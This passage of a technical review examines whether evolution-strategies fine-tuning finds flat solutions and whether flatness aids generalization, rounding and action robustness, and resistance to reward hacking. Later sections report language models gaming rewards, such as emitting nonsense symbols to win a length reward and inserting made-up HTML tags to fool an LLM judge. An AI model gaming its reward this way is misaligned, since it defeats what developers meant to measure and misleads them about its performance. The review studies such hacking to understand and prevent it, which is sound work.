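ES might still do well on this task, even though it penalises the plain trace. The plain trace is the sum of uᵢ² + vᵢ², and each of these terms is at least 2|uᵢvᵢ|. ES can reduce the trace at first by balancing u and v, which doesn't change the function. Once they are balanced, the trace can only fall further if ES finds a different function with a smaller sum of |uᵢvᵢ|, which favours solutions that use few inputs. Rescaling makes the trace a poor way to compare finished networks, but a method that keeps reducing the trace can eventually reach the point where rescaling can't lower it any more and only a change of function can. Reaching that point would take many updates at the noise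 scales used for language models.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that even for two-layer ReLU networks, whether flatness leads to good generalization depends on the architecture and the data. In some cases, flatness provably implies good generalization. In others, some of the flattest networks generalize badly, and so do the networks found by algorithms that minimise sharpness. In a third group, some of the flattest networks generalize badly, but the algorithms still find ones that generalize well, so flatness can't be the whole reason for the algorithms' success.

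*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) likewise found that both sharp and flat networks can generalize perfectly on made-up tasks, and related their sharpness to the shape of the boundary between classes. A task may require a sharp solution. The Narrowing Path does, and ES stopped short of the highest reward there.

### ES-trained networks on unseen problems

Zhang and colleagues came closest to a controlled test when they trained linear classifiers with both ES and gradient descent. ES found flatter solutions, but they were no more accurate on the test sets. Both methods used every training example at each step, so batch noise couldn't affect the result. The test sets had 26,147 and 39,861 examples, enough to reveal a difference of about one percentage point.

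For logistic regression, the extra flatness might not have helped because the trace can fall without changing any of the classifier's decisions. The trace is the average of p(1 − p) times the squared length of the input, where p is the predicted probability, so it falls as the classifier becomes more confident.

Their language-model experiment can't isolate the effect of flatness, because the two methods usually ended with different training losses.

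*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* has a similar problem, because it compares ES with GRPO without matching their training scores. Both methods also converged on all four tasks without overfitting, so there was little overfitting for flatness to prevent.

A more direct sign of how much flatness ES finds on its own comes from adding a method that looks for more. Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *ESSAM*, combined ES with SAM. Their method scores copies in two rounds per update. The first round locates a perturbed point, as SAM does, and the second estimates the update from there. These are the average accuracies on GSM8K:

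| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ES | 75.97% |
| PPO | 77.72% |
| ESSAM | 78.27% |
| GRPO | 78.34% |

The 2.3-point gain from adding SAM suggests that ES alone had not found all the flatness that helps on new problems. SAM could help even if ES had reduced the trace, because a solution with a small trace can still have a few sharp directions, and SAM looks for the worst one.

However, the gain may not come from flatness. The second round of scoring gives ESSAM more information per update, so it may have learned the training problems better. SAM may also help in other ways, as the results of Wen and colleagues suggest. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to compare the ES and ESSAM models on their training scores and curvature as well as their test accuracy.

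Plain ES also finished 2.4 points behind GRPO in test accuracy, even though GRPO adds no noise to the parameters, so any robustness ES gained did not give it an advantage over GRPO on the test set in these runs.

*SharpZO* (2025) also adds a search for flatness to ES, to tune the prompts of models that handle images and text. It starts with a sharpness-aware ES stage, then switches to a more local search that also uses only scores. It did up to 7% better on average than earlier methods that avoid backpropagation. But the two stages differ from those methods in several ways, so the improvement can't be credited to flatness alone.

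There is still no controlled evidence that the ES preference for robust parameters makes language models generalize better. The robustness tests on control tasks don't provide any, because they used the same tasks the networks had trained on. A proper test would take ES and GRPO models with the same training score and compare them both on new problems and with noise added to their parameters. Some of that noise should be scaled to the weights, to detect rebalancing that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The ES populations should also be large enough to limit drift.

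## Whether parameter robustness protects against other disturbances

Gaussian noise rarely affects the parameters of deployed networks. More often, developers round the parameters to save memory, motors respond imprecisely, floors are more slippery than in the simulator, or users try to make a model misbehave. How much ES helps depends on how closely the disturbance resembles the noise used in training.

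### What weight noise can imitate

A small change Δ to the parameters changes a network's outputs by about JΔ. J is the Jacobian, a table with one row per output and one column per parameter, whose entries are the rates at which each parameter changes each output. The noise in an ES copy therefore shifts the outputs by σJε. Over many copies, these shifts have the covariance

σ²JJᵀ

ES favours networks that still score well when their outputs shift in this way, so it should also help against any other disturbance that shifts the outputs by similar amounts in similar directions. ES does not select for tolerance to disturbances that shift the outputs much further, or in ways that no change to the weights could.

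Take a layer with two inputs and one output, w·x. Noise in the weights shifts the output in proportion to the length of x, and noise in the inputs shifts it in proportion to the length of w. These two layers give the same output:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights w | (3, 4) | (300, 400) |
| Inputs x | (4, 3) | (0.04, 0.03) |
| Output | 24 | 24 |
| Typical shift from noise of 0.1 in each weight | 0.5 | 0.005 |
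| Typical shift from noise of 0.1 in each input | 0.5 | 50 |

In the first layer, weight noise and input noise have exactly the same effect, so the layer tolerates both equally well. The second layer is a hundred times less sensitive to weight noise than the first, but a hundred times more sensitive to input noise.

Parameter robustness gives no protection against changes to an input that is always zero in training. With weights (1, 1000) and inputs (1, 0), the output is 1, and noise in the second weight has no effect. If the second input rises to 0.01 after deployment, the output jumps to 11. Because the second weight doesn't affect the reward during training, ES can't detect this danger, and the weight drifts at random.

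### Rounding the weights

Rounding, or quantization, is the disturbance most like ES noise, because it also changes every weight slightly. Suppose a group of weights runs from −0.05 to 0.05. Rounding to the nearest level on a 4-bit grid, which has 15 steps, causes errors with a standard deviation of about 0.0019. On an 8-bit grid, which has 255 steps, the standard deviation is about 0.00011. With the usual σ of about 0.001, the 8-bit model would be much closer to the centre than the ES copies are, while the 4-bit model would be about twice as far away as the copies. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the error, and the 4-bit errors are 17 times as large as the 8-bit errors, so 4-bit rounding should do 289 times as much of this damage.

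Armstrong (2026), in *When Flat Minima Fail*, argues that flatness doesn't protect a model from coarse rounding. Armstrong rounded 154 saved versions of Pythia-160m, a language model with 160 million parameters, from different points in its training. The measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

| Training step | Perplexity | Rise after 4-bit rounding | Rise after 8-bit rounding |
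|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40.1 | 6.8% | 0.04% |
| 70,000 | 33.7 | 11.4% | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% |
| 143,000 | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% |

The damage from 8-bit rounding also grew about sevenfold after step 70,000, although Armstrong describes 8-bit rounding as immune to the problem and concludes that the cause must be specific to the coarse 4-bit grid. If we convert perplexity back to loss, 4-bit rounding did 231 times as much damage as 8-bit rounding at the end of training. This is close to 289, the ratio expected if both grids covered the same range, and the 8-bit grid covered larger groups of weights, which should lower the ratio. The network therefore seems to have become more sensitive to weight errors of every size.

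Armstrong also says that a model can collapse even when its largest Hessian eigenvalue is near zero. This is possible if many tiny curvatures add up. With rounding errors of 0.002, an average curvature of only 0.006 per parameter would be enough to cause the final 4-bit damage. The smoothed objective of ES penalises the trace, which is the right quantity here because it sums these curvatures.

Ordinary training settings also affect how well a model survives rounding. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) studied models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that rounding error and validation loss diverge once the learning rate decays, largely regardless of the amount of data. This would fit the stability limit of gradient descent, which allows sharper solutions as the learning rate falls. The ES preference for flatness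 should remain.

Explicitly searching for flatness has given only modest protection. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding raised the perplexity of a 70-million-parameter model by 11.12% after training with AdamW, a standard gradient method, and by about 10.4% when sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) was added. SAM didn't help plain SGD. The choice of underlying optimizer mattered more than adding SAM, with increases ranging from 10.2% to 14.6%.

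Developers can also include the rounding in training. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) explains that this penalises sharp regions, because the rounding error raises the loss there. Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu (2026), in *Quantized Evolution Strategies*, do the equivalent with ES by training models whose weights are already rounded, so each copy's noise has to be a whole number of grid steps. An update of less than half a step would round to zero, so they carry the remainder over to the next update. If every update were a fifth of a step and none of the remainder decayed, the weight would move on the third update.

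After 300 updates on Countdown, the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model had risen from 2.8% to 31.9% with 4-bit weights and from 4.5% to 37.4% with 8-bit weights. These scores are for the rounded model itself, so developers don't need to round it afterwards and risk losing accuracy. *Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization* instead perturbs the scale factors that convert the grid levels into weights. That noise scales whole groups of weights together, so any preference it creates would be for models that tolerate such scaling.

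These experiments don't show whether a model trained with ES at full precision survives rounding better than one trained with GRPO. Dailey and colleagues found that noise of 0.001 lowered the Sudoku scores of their ES models, so rounding errors of that size would probably lower them too. A fair test would compare ES and GRPO models that had the same score before rounding.

### Noise in the actions

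Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, present a theorem that connects robustness to parameter changes with robustness to action changes. They call a policy E-flat if its expected reward stays exactly the same under every parameter change of length up to E, and Δ-action robust if its expected reward stays exactly the same when its actions shift by up to Δ.

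The proof assumes that the network computes an average action and adds Gaussian noise of fixed covariance to it. Shifting the average then has the same effect as shifting the action itself. A parameter change ε shifts the average by about Jε, so if the reward survives the parameter change, it also survives that shift. Lee and Yoon conclude that an E-flat policy is Δ-action robust for a Δ that satisfies

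Δ ≤ ‖J‖E + O(E²)

where ‖J‖ is the most that J can stretch a vector. But this is an upper limit on the shifts the policy tolerates, and a guarantee needs a lower limit. The proof shows that every small parameter change produces a tolerable shift, but not that a parameter change can produce every shift.

A two-wheeled robot can be robust to changes in its policy's parameters but not to changes in its wheel speeds. Suppose the policy has one parameter, b, and sends speed b to both wheels. The reward is the same for any b from 1 to 3, minus a penalty of 100 times the squared difference between the wheel speeds. At b = 2 the policy is E-flat with E = 1, and ‖J‖E is 1.41. If a disturbance changes the speeds to 2.1 and 1.9, a shift of only 0.14, the robot loses 4 points. Parameter noise can't expose this weakness because it always changes both speeds equally.

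The theorem becomes a guarantee only if the Jacobian J can produce every possible shift. The policy then tolerates shifts of up to about E times the smallest factor by which J stretches, rather than the largest. Over a whole episode, J has a row for every action at every step, and one parameter change has to produce all the shifts at once, so the smallest factor could be tiny.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) relax the requirement that the reward stay constant and allow it to fall by a set amount. They also explain that the argument doesn't transfer directly to language models because it assumes Gaussian actions and a distance between actions, which is hard to define for text.

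The experiments of Lee and Yoon are stronger evidence than the theorem, though they concern gradient training with SAM rather than ES. They trained three simulated robots with PPO, with PPO plus SAM, and with RARL, which trains an adversary to disturb the robot as it learns. They repeated each experiment five times and averaged 100 test runs each time. The table gives the share of its normal reward that each policy kept under a disturbance:

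| Disturbance | Robot | PPO | RARL | PPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise of 0.2 | HalfCheetah | 31% | 68% | 76% |
| | Hopper (one leg) | 46% | 58% | 61% |
| | Walker2d (two legs) | 12% | 19% | 40% |
| Torso 20% heavier | HalfCheetah | 80% | 92% | 95% |
| | Hopper | 48% | 98% | 100% |
| | Walker2d | 16% | 99% | 102% |
| Friction 12% lower | HalfCheetah | 101% | 99% | 100% |
| | Hopper | 51% | 69% | 78% |
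| | Walker2d | 95% | 64% | 101% |

SAM clearly helped against action noise on all three robots. It also made the solutions flatter. The largest Hessian eigenvalue fell from about 15,200 to 276 on HalfCheetah and from 7,240 to 272 on Walker2d. On Hopper it fell only from 131 to 81, yet SAM still made the policies much more robust. The policies trained with SAM also earned higher rewards under normal conditions (6,523 against 4,758 on HalfCheetah, for instance), so some of their robustness may come from walking better.

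How action noise affects performance under ES depends on the size of the noise. Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, added noise to the actions of three simulated walkers during ES training. Noise of 0.01 improved performance on two of them and made no significant difference on the third. Noise of about 1, the level PPO starts with, worsened performance on all three.

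Their Atari agents suggest that this is because a deterministic policy can do well with noisy parameters and still depend on staying in exactly the right place. In *Centipede* and *Breakout*, agents trained with ES moved to one position and stayed there for most of the game. PPO's random actions would keep knocking an agent out of position, so PPO agents learned to play from many places. The ES strategy worked better than PPO's in *Centipede* and worse in *Breakout*.

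### Changed physics and starting conditions

When a robot gets heavier or the floor more slippery, the same action has a different effect. Lee and Yoon argue only informally that flat solutions should handle such changes better, and their theorem doesn't cover them. In their experiments, PPO with SAM kept more of its reward than plain PPO in every test of mass and friction except HalfCheetah on the slippery floor, where neither lost much.

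Some changes in physics resemble changes in weights. Suppose extra mass makes every motor act as if it had 83% of its strength. Multiplying the weights of the policy's last layer by 0.83 would have the same effect. If those weights form a vector of length 10, this moves them 1.7 units in one direction. ES noise of 0.02 typically moves them only 0.02 units in that direction, so ES tests a much milder version of the disturbance. Other changes take the robot into states it never reached in training, where the Jacobian may be quite different. ES may help a little here, because its noisy copies reach some states that the undisturbed policy would not.

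*Back to Basics* tested finished ES policies on Atari games that began with up to 30 moves in which the agent did nothing, so the same network faced slightly different starting conditions. One network trained on *Pong* averaged 11.2 over 30 games, with a standard deviation of 17.8. Scores in *Pong* run from −21 to 21, so this network must have won some games easily and lost others badly. Another, trained on *Breakout*, averaged 105.7 with a standard deviation of 158.

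Both networks came from an older form of ES that keeps only the best 50 of 798 copies. OpenAI's version, which uses the ranks of all the copies, gave much less varied results on these two games. Training had used the same random delays, but the older algorithm scored each copy on a single playthrough, so a copy could succeed because of a lucky start.

The usual way to make a policy robust to changes in its environment is to vary the environment during training. Milano and Nolfi found that ES can perform poorly when trained this way. In *Slime Volley*, a simple volleyball game, an agent's early score depends mainly on where the game launches the ball. PPO learned to play well because it estimates how much reward to expect from each situation, which removes much of the effect of this luck. ES failed until each random launch was followed by its mirror image, which made the scores less noisy.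 It improved further when both copies in each mirrored pair were tested under the same conditions. A developer who relies on ES for robustness to new physics may therefore have to reduce the effect of luck on the scores first.

### Altered inputs

*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) tested ES and six other methods on 13 games, with noise in the images and with noise in the weights. It used three networks for each method on each game.

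When noise was added to the images, networks trained with ES, policy gradients or a genetic algorithm all lost less of their normal score than networks trained to predict the value of each action. The first three approaches all learn a policy directly, but the policy gradient methods don't use parameter noise, so the ES preference for robust parameters can't account for the whole pattern. The methods that predict values also had higher scores to begin with, so their scores had further to fall.

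In Such and colleagues' weight-noise test, the two policy gradient methods were more robust than ES, though the trend was not conclusive. Such and colleagues had expected methods that train with parameter noise to tolerate it best, as Lehman and colleagues had found with the simulated humanoid. The test perturbed only the convolutional layers, which process the image first, because the later layers differed between methods. ES had perturbed all the layers during training, so its networks may have been more robust to noise in every layer than to noise in the convolutional layers alone. Still, ES showed no clear robustness to weight noise in this test that could have carried over to the images.

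### One steep direction among a million

Noise in weights, actions or images is random, but an attacker can choose the most damaging disturbance. Suppose a network with a million parameters earns a reward of 1. Moving its parameters a distance x along one steep direction lowers the reward by x², and the other directions have no effect. With σ = 0.001, every ES copy is about 1 unit from the centre, but typically only 0.001 units away along the steep direction.

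| Parameter change of length 1 | Reward lost |
|---|---|
| Average of random copies | 0.000001 |
| Worst of a million random copies | About 0.000025 |
| Change along the steep direction | 1 |

In general, for a smooth peak, the worst change of a given length does more damage than the average one by a factor of

d · λ / Tr

Here d is the number of parameters, λ is the largest curvature of the loss and Tr is the sum of its curvatures. The factor is 1 if every direction is equally curved and d if only one is curved. For a four-billion-parameter model with only 100 curved directions, all equally curved, it is 40 million. If large language models have only a few curved directions, as Liang and colleagues suggest, their tolerance to random noise is almost no evidence about the worst case.

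*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) notes that some backdoor attacks change a model's weights, and it measures average and worst-case flatness separately. Later fine-tuning also changes the weights in a chosen direction rather than a random one, whether or not anyone means harm.

Most attackers can change only the inputs, but there too a deliberate attack can do far more harm than random noise of the same size. Suppose a layer multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Random noise of 0.01 in each pixel typically shifts the output by 0.01. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01, in whichever direction does the most harm, shifts it by 1. If each pixel has a value of about 1, weight noise of 0.001 shifts the output by about 0.1. A layer trained to tolerate that weight noise would easily withstand the random pixel noise, but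 the attack shifts its output ten times as far as the weight noise does.

SAM looks for the steep directions that ES misses, so we can't assume that ES would match Lee and Yoon's results. On Hopper, SAM worked best when it moved the parameters by 0.01 in the direction that seemed worst, and training became unstable at 0.05. Their policy networks have roughly 10,000 parameters, so ES with σ = 0.02 would move the parameters by about 2 units in a random direction. A network may tolerate that move even if a move of 0.05 in a bad direction disrupts training.

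Protection from attacks usually requires training against them. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that robustness to attacks conflicts with high reward in practice, even though theory suggests that a policy could have both. Parameter flatness and input flatness can complement each other. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) applied worst-case flattening to image generators and found that it worked best on the parameters and the images given to the reward model together.

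## Whether reward hacks sit in narrow regions

A reward only approximates what the developer wants, so a model may learn to score highly without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Qiu and colleagues argue that ES is less prone to this reward hacking because it needs a whole neighbourhood of networks to score well. In their view, noisy copies of a network that hacks the reward usually score badly, so ES is unlikely to move towards it.

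In the abstract of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning version of their paper, Qiu and colleagues claim "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" for ES. In their February 2026 preprint, they make the stronger claim that ES is inherently less susceptible. They also suggest there that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails, which their experiments did not test. As support, they cite Lehman and colleagues, who measured tolerance to parameter noise, not reward hacking.

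### Rewarding a model for short answers

The evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-7B to answer briefly, with a reward that depends only on length:

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

The two training questions were a sum with the answer "8" and a logic question about penguins with the answer "No". A meaningless symbol in place of "8" would get full marks.

Qiu and colleagues ran 1,000 updates with each method, using 30 copies for ES and 30 answers per question for GRPO, and repeated every setting four times. They then sampled 20 answers to each of eight new questions, such as the capital of France. On their scale, 1 is a perfect reward and 0 means that the length is wrong by 2,000 characters. GRPO can include a penalty, with weight β, on the KL divergence from the original model. ES had no such penalty. These settings had an average reward above 0.85:

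| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

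With the two weakest penalties, some GRPO models produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Qiu and colleagues left these models out of the averages, so the first two rows cover fewer than four runs each. A slightly stronger penalty prevented the hacking without lowering the reward, but finding the right strength requires a search.

ES gave more consistent results and changed the model's outputs less for a similar reward. The smaller change may be specific to this task, since *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* later found that ES changed a model's answers on other tasks more than GRPO did.

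None of the twelve ES runs hacked the reward, including those at a third noise scale, 0.0005. This is a small sample, and a method that hacks in one run out of five would still produce no hacks in twelve runs about 7% of the time.

ES does learn, so a failure to learn does not explain why it didn't hack the reward. On Countdown, with the same number of scored answers, ES beat every version of PPO and GRPO that Qiu and colleagues tried, on all seven models. The three-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 10.0% to 60.5% with ES and to 43.8% with the best alternative. The smallest model had the narrowest gap, with 14.4% for ES and 13.5% for the best alternative.

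On the length task, however, ES did not earn all the available reward. Its average of 0.889 means the answers were still about 220 characters too long. A model that answered every test question with a single meaningless symbol would score about 0.999. Either ES avoided that solution because nearby parameter settings scored poorly, or it never found it.

### A hack that ES may never have met

GRPO samples tokens at random during training, while each ES copy always picks the most likely token. Suppose the original model answers with a nonsense symbol once in 10,000 attempts. GRPO samples about 60,000 answers in 1,000 updates, so it would sample this hack about six times even if training never made it more likely. The hacked answer is much shorter than the others and gets a much higher reward, so GRPO makes it more probable. An ES copy produces the symbol only if parameter noise makes it the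 most likely token, which may never happen.

Qiu and colleagues offer this explanation as well as the one about neighbourhoods. They write that randomness at every token increases the chance of sampling "a single hacking action", and give the nonsense symbol as an example. If that is the whole explanation, hacked solutions need not sit in narrow regions, and ES would not protect against hacks that parameter noise could easily produce.

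Comparing the three noise scales does not clearly separate the explanations. The trace penalty at σ = 0.0005 is only a ninth of the penalty at 0.0015, so if the width of the solution mattered, the runs with the least noise should have been the most likely to hack the reward. None of them did, but that setting also missed the cutoff of 0.85, so those runs may not have optimised the reward enough to hack it.

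Qiu and colleagues did not measure the reward around the hacked models. Doing so would take little compute. One experiment could make 30 noisy copies, with σ = 0.001, of a GRPO model that outputs nonsense and of another that gives short, correct answers, then compare how much reward they lose. A second could start ES from the hacked model and check whether training moves it away from the hack. A third could let the ES copies sample their tokens, so that both methods could find the hack.

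### How narrow a hack would have to be

The formula for smoothing a Gaussian peak tells us when the argument about neighbours could work. Suppose the hacked solution is a peak of width w in k directions and flat in all the others. Averaging over the cloud multiplies its height by

(1 + σ²/w²)^(−k/2)

| Narrow directions k | σ/w = 0.01 | σ/w = 0.1 | σ/w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.95% | 95% | 3% |
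| 100 | 99.5% | 61% | Almost nothing |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.7% | Almost nothing |

If the noise is a tenth of the peak's width, a hack that is narrow in ten directions keeps nearly all its reward, while one that is narrow in a thousand directions loses nearly all of it. Evolution strategies could therefore avoid some hacks but not others. Nobody knows how wide the peak is for a hacked language model, or in how many directions it is narrow.

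The honest solution also loses height under smoothing, as the Sudoku models of Dailey and colleagues did. ES favours the honest solution only if the hack's extra loss outweighs its higher reward. If the hack scores twice as much and σ/w is 0.1 for both, the hack must be narrow in about 139 more directions than the honest solution for their smoothed heights to be equal.

On the length task, nonsense has no such advantage, because a short correct answer gets at least as much reward. Even a small difference in the width of their regions could then determine which one evolution strategies favour. When a hack earns far more reward than an honest solution, the honest solution's region has to be wide enough to make up for the whole difference in reward.

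### One high score in a thousand

A rare hack can dominate an ES update if its reward is large enough. Suppose 999 copies out of 1,000 get a reward of 1 and the last one finds a hack worth 100. The mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 3.1, so the hacked copy has a z-score of 31.6 and each of the others has −0.03. The update therefore points almost entirely towards the hacked copy. With a learning rate of half the noise scale, it moves the parameters 1.6% of the way there.

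That small move can start a rapid change. For example, a copy might find the hack whenever its noise in one particular direction exceeds 3.09σ, which happens once in 1,000 draws. One average update would raise the chance to 1.2 in 1,000. If every update followed the average, half the copies would use the hack after about 19 updates.

This hack is rare at first, but it is broad, because it works everywhere beyond a boundary. A narrow hack would seldom turn up even once. If a copy must land within 0.1σ of the right value in several directions, its chance is at most 8% for each direction, so its chance of meeting the condition in all of them is at most about 1 in 2,000 for three directions and 1 in 100 billion for ten. The hacks that ES finds will therefore tend to be broad enough for it to learn.

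Converting rewards to z-scores also limits the influence of a single outlier. With 30 copies, an outlier can't have a z-score above 5.4, however large its reward. Using ranks instead would weaken it further, but Qiu and colleagues left them out to keep their method simple. Their length reward has a maximum, though, so a hack could not outscore a short, correct answer by a factor of 100.

### Hacks with plenty of neighbours

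ES estimates the slope of an average reward and climbs it, much as policy gradient methods do, so we might expect it to hack rewards just as often. ES does favour broader solutions when σ is not too small, but this makes hacking less likely only if hacks are narrower than honest solutions. Whether a solution counts as a hack depends on what the developer intended, and the reward contains no information about that. It would therefore be surprising if hacks always had a particular shape in parameter space.

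Some hacks could even occupy broader regions than the honest alternative. Suppose a model answers every question with the same symbol, and that symbol's token leads all the others by 10 whatever the question. If parameter noise typically shifts this lead by 2, almost every noisy copy would still produce the symbol. A correct answer might need five tokens in a row, each with a lead of only 2. Each token would survive the noise 84% of the time, and if the shifts were independent, only 42% of the copies would give the whole answer.

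*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a model that often hacked even before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check decides whether an answer is right. Before training, the check accepted 69.5% of the model's test answers, but only 30.5% were correct, so 56.2% of the accepted answers were hacks. After GRPO training on just 320 sampled answers, the check accepted 99.4%, but only 2.2% were correct, and the share of hacks among accepted answers rose to 97.8%.

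The experiment used only GRPO. An earlier round of fine-tuning had set the starting mixture, so the experiment doesn't show how common hacks are in ordinary models. But if a model already produces so many hacks, small parameter changes are unlikely to remove them all. Many of the copies ES first samples would then hack the reward, and those that hacked it most would score highest.

### From flat solutions to accurate rewards

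Ackermann and colleagues give the most careful argument that flatness can help. They distinguish the true reward, which is what the developer wants, from the proxy reward used in training. Their method is gradient regularization, which adds a penalty to policy gradient training:

maximise J − γ|∇J|²

J is the average proxy reward and γ is the strength of the penalty. Training therefore avoids places where the reward is steep, and they argue that this leads it to flatter maxima.

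The next step goes from parameters to actions. Suppose no parameter change up to a certain length lowers the average proxy reward by more than L. As in the theorem of Lee and Yoon, the average reward then also tolerates certain shifts in the action, and this limits how steep the proxy reward can be around the policy's average action. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the actions have Gaussian noise Z of fixed size and that the slope of the proxy reward changes by at most b per unit of action. If the policy tolerates shifts of size D, the slope at the average action is at most

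G = L/D + bD/2 + b · E|Z|

If two actions are less than δ apart, their proxy rewards differ by more than K, and K/δ is greater than G, then at least one of them must lie further than (K/δ − G)/b from the average. When that distance is large enough, Gaussian noise rarely produces such an action.

Suppose there is a single action variable, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and b = 50, D = 0.2, K = 3 and δ = 0.1. If the allowed loss L is 0.5, at most 0.04% of sampled pairs can be close together but differ in reward by more than 3. If L is 2.5, the limit rises to 18%. A flatter maximum therefore lowers the limit on the share of such pairs.

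The last step connects these pairs to mistakes in the proxy. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true reward changes by at most a factor M times the distance between two actions. If two nearby actions have very different proxy rewards, the proxy must then be wrong about the size of the difference. They measure its errors with the Bradley–Terry loss, which is high when the proxy's scores predict preferences between pairs of answers badly. Compared with the true reward, the proxy's extra loss is at least

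2 · (s(K) − s(Mδ))² · P

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and P is the share of sharp pairs. With K = 3 and Mδ = 0.5, the extra loss is at least 0.039 if 18% of pairs are sharp, and at least 0.0001 if 0.04% are.

Together, the two results do not establish that flatness makes the proxy accurate. Flatness limits the number of sharp pairs, and sharp pairs guarantee a certain amount of error, but the proxy could still be badly wrong for other reasons even if there were no sharp pairs. The first result also inherits a weakness from Lee and Yoon's theorem, which gives an upper limit on D when a guarantee needs a lower limit.

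Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the true reward may change abruptly in reasoning tasks. In maths, the answers "42" and "43" look almost the same, but only one may be correct, so a large difference in their rewards can be right.

### Models that fool a judge

The experiments are more persuasive. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K school maths, using another language model as a judge. The judge was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without regularization, the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to add brackets and made-up HTML tags that confused the judge. The judge's scores rose steeply, while the model's real accuracy peaked early.

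They also trained models with a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format. These are the accuracies on test problems:

| Reward | Model size | Original | GRPO alone | With KL penalty | With gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
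| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Gradient regularization improved on plain GRPO by 20 and 66 points when models could fool the judge, but by only 4 and 3 points with the rule. If it only made training better in general, we would expect the gains to be more similar. The method also added little time to training. In the runs on harder maths, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and regularization lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

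The results were similar when the proxy was a reward model trained on preferences between answers. On a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 nano compared each model's answers with reference answers. The three-billion-parameter model won 44.2% of the comparisons after plain GRPO, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization.

Ackermann and colleagues also count some other failures as hacking. On the harder MATH problems, plain GRPO kept improving on the easiest fifth of questions after 250 steps, from 87.0% to 87.9%, but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest fifth. With regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. This is useful, but a model that gets easy questions right is still doing what the reward was meant to measure.

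### Steep while learning, flat when finished

Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness much as a study of ES would. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. At each checkpoint, they made 32 random changes to the parameters and recorded the largest drop in proxy reward. They used a KL penalty and periodically reset its reference point to the current model. After each reset, the gradient rose sharply while the reward was climbing. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness and the proxy's errors all fell together.

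The resets raised the share of summaries preferred to the reference from 62.2% to 78.1% for this model. They also improved two of the three other models, by 8 and 16 points, but made almost no difference to the third. A weaker KL penalty did not give the same improvement, so the resets did more than loosen the constraint. The link between sharpness and error is less certain, because both could have changed as training progressed without one affecting the other.

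The gradient also grew when models began to hack the judge, which Ackermann and colleagues take as a sign that hacks are sharp. But a reward is steep while a model is learning any new trick. Suppose a model uses a hack with probability p, gets a reward of 1 when it does and 0 otherwise, and has one parameter that sets the log-odds of p. The slope of the average reward is p(1 − p):

| Chance of using the hack | Slope |
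|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

The slope is greatest halfway through the model's shift to the hack and almost disappears once the model always uses it. A developer can treat a rising gradient as a warning that something is changing, but the finished hack may be very flat. Gradient regularization could still help by penalizing the steep slope along the way. ES adds no such penalty, because on a straight slope the smoothed reward equals the reward at the centre.

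The two methods also move the parameters in different directions. Gradient regularization moves them along the gradient and estimates its penalty from how the gradient changes. ES moves them in random directions, so its copies barely move along any one steep direction. A hack that is sharp in only a few directions might therefore raise the gradient penalty but hardly affect the ES average. This makes the success of gradient regularization weak evidence that ES would resist the same hacks.

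Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour maxima that are flat but incorrect. Regularization could then cause reward hacking, and a low gradient would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this in their experiments and know of no proxy rewards with such maxima. The length reward comes close, however, since it gives almost any very short string a nearly maximum score. A preference for flatness can't correct a reward that is too high throughout a region, because every copy in the cloud gets the inflated reward.

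## What parameter robustness means for the stability of goals

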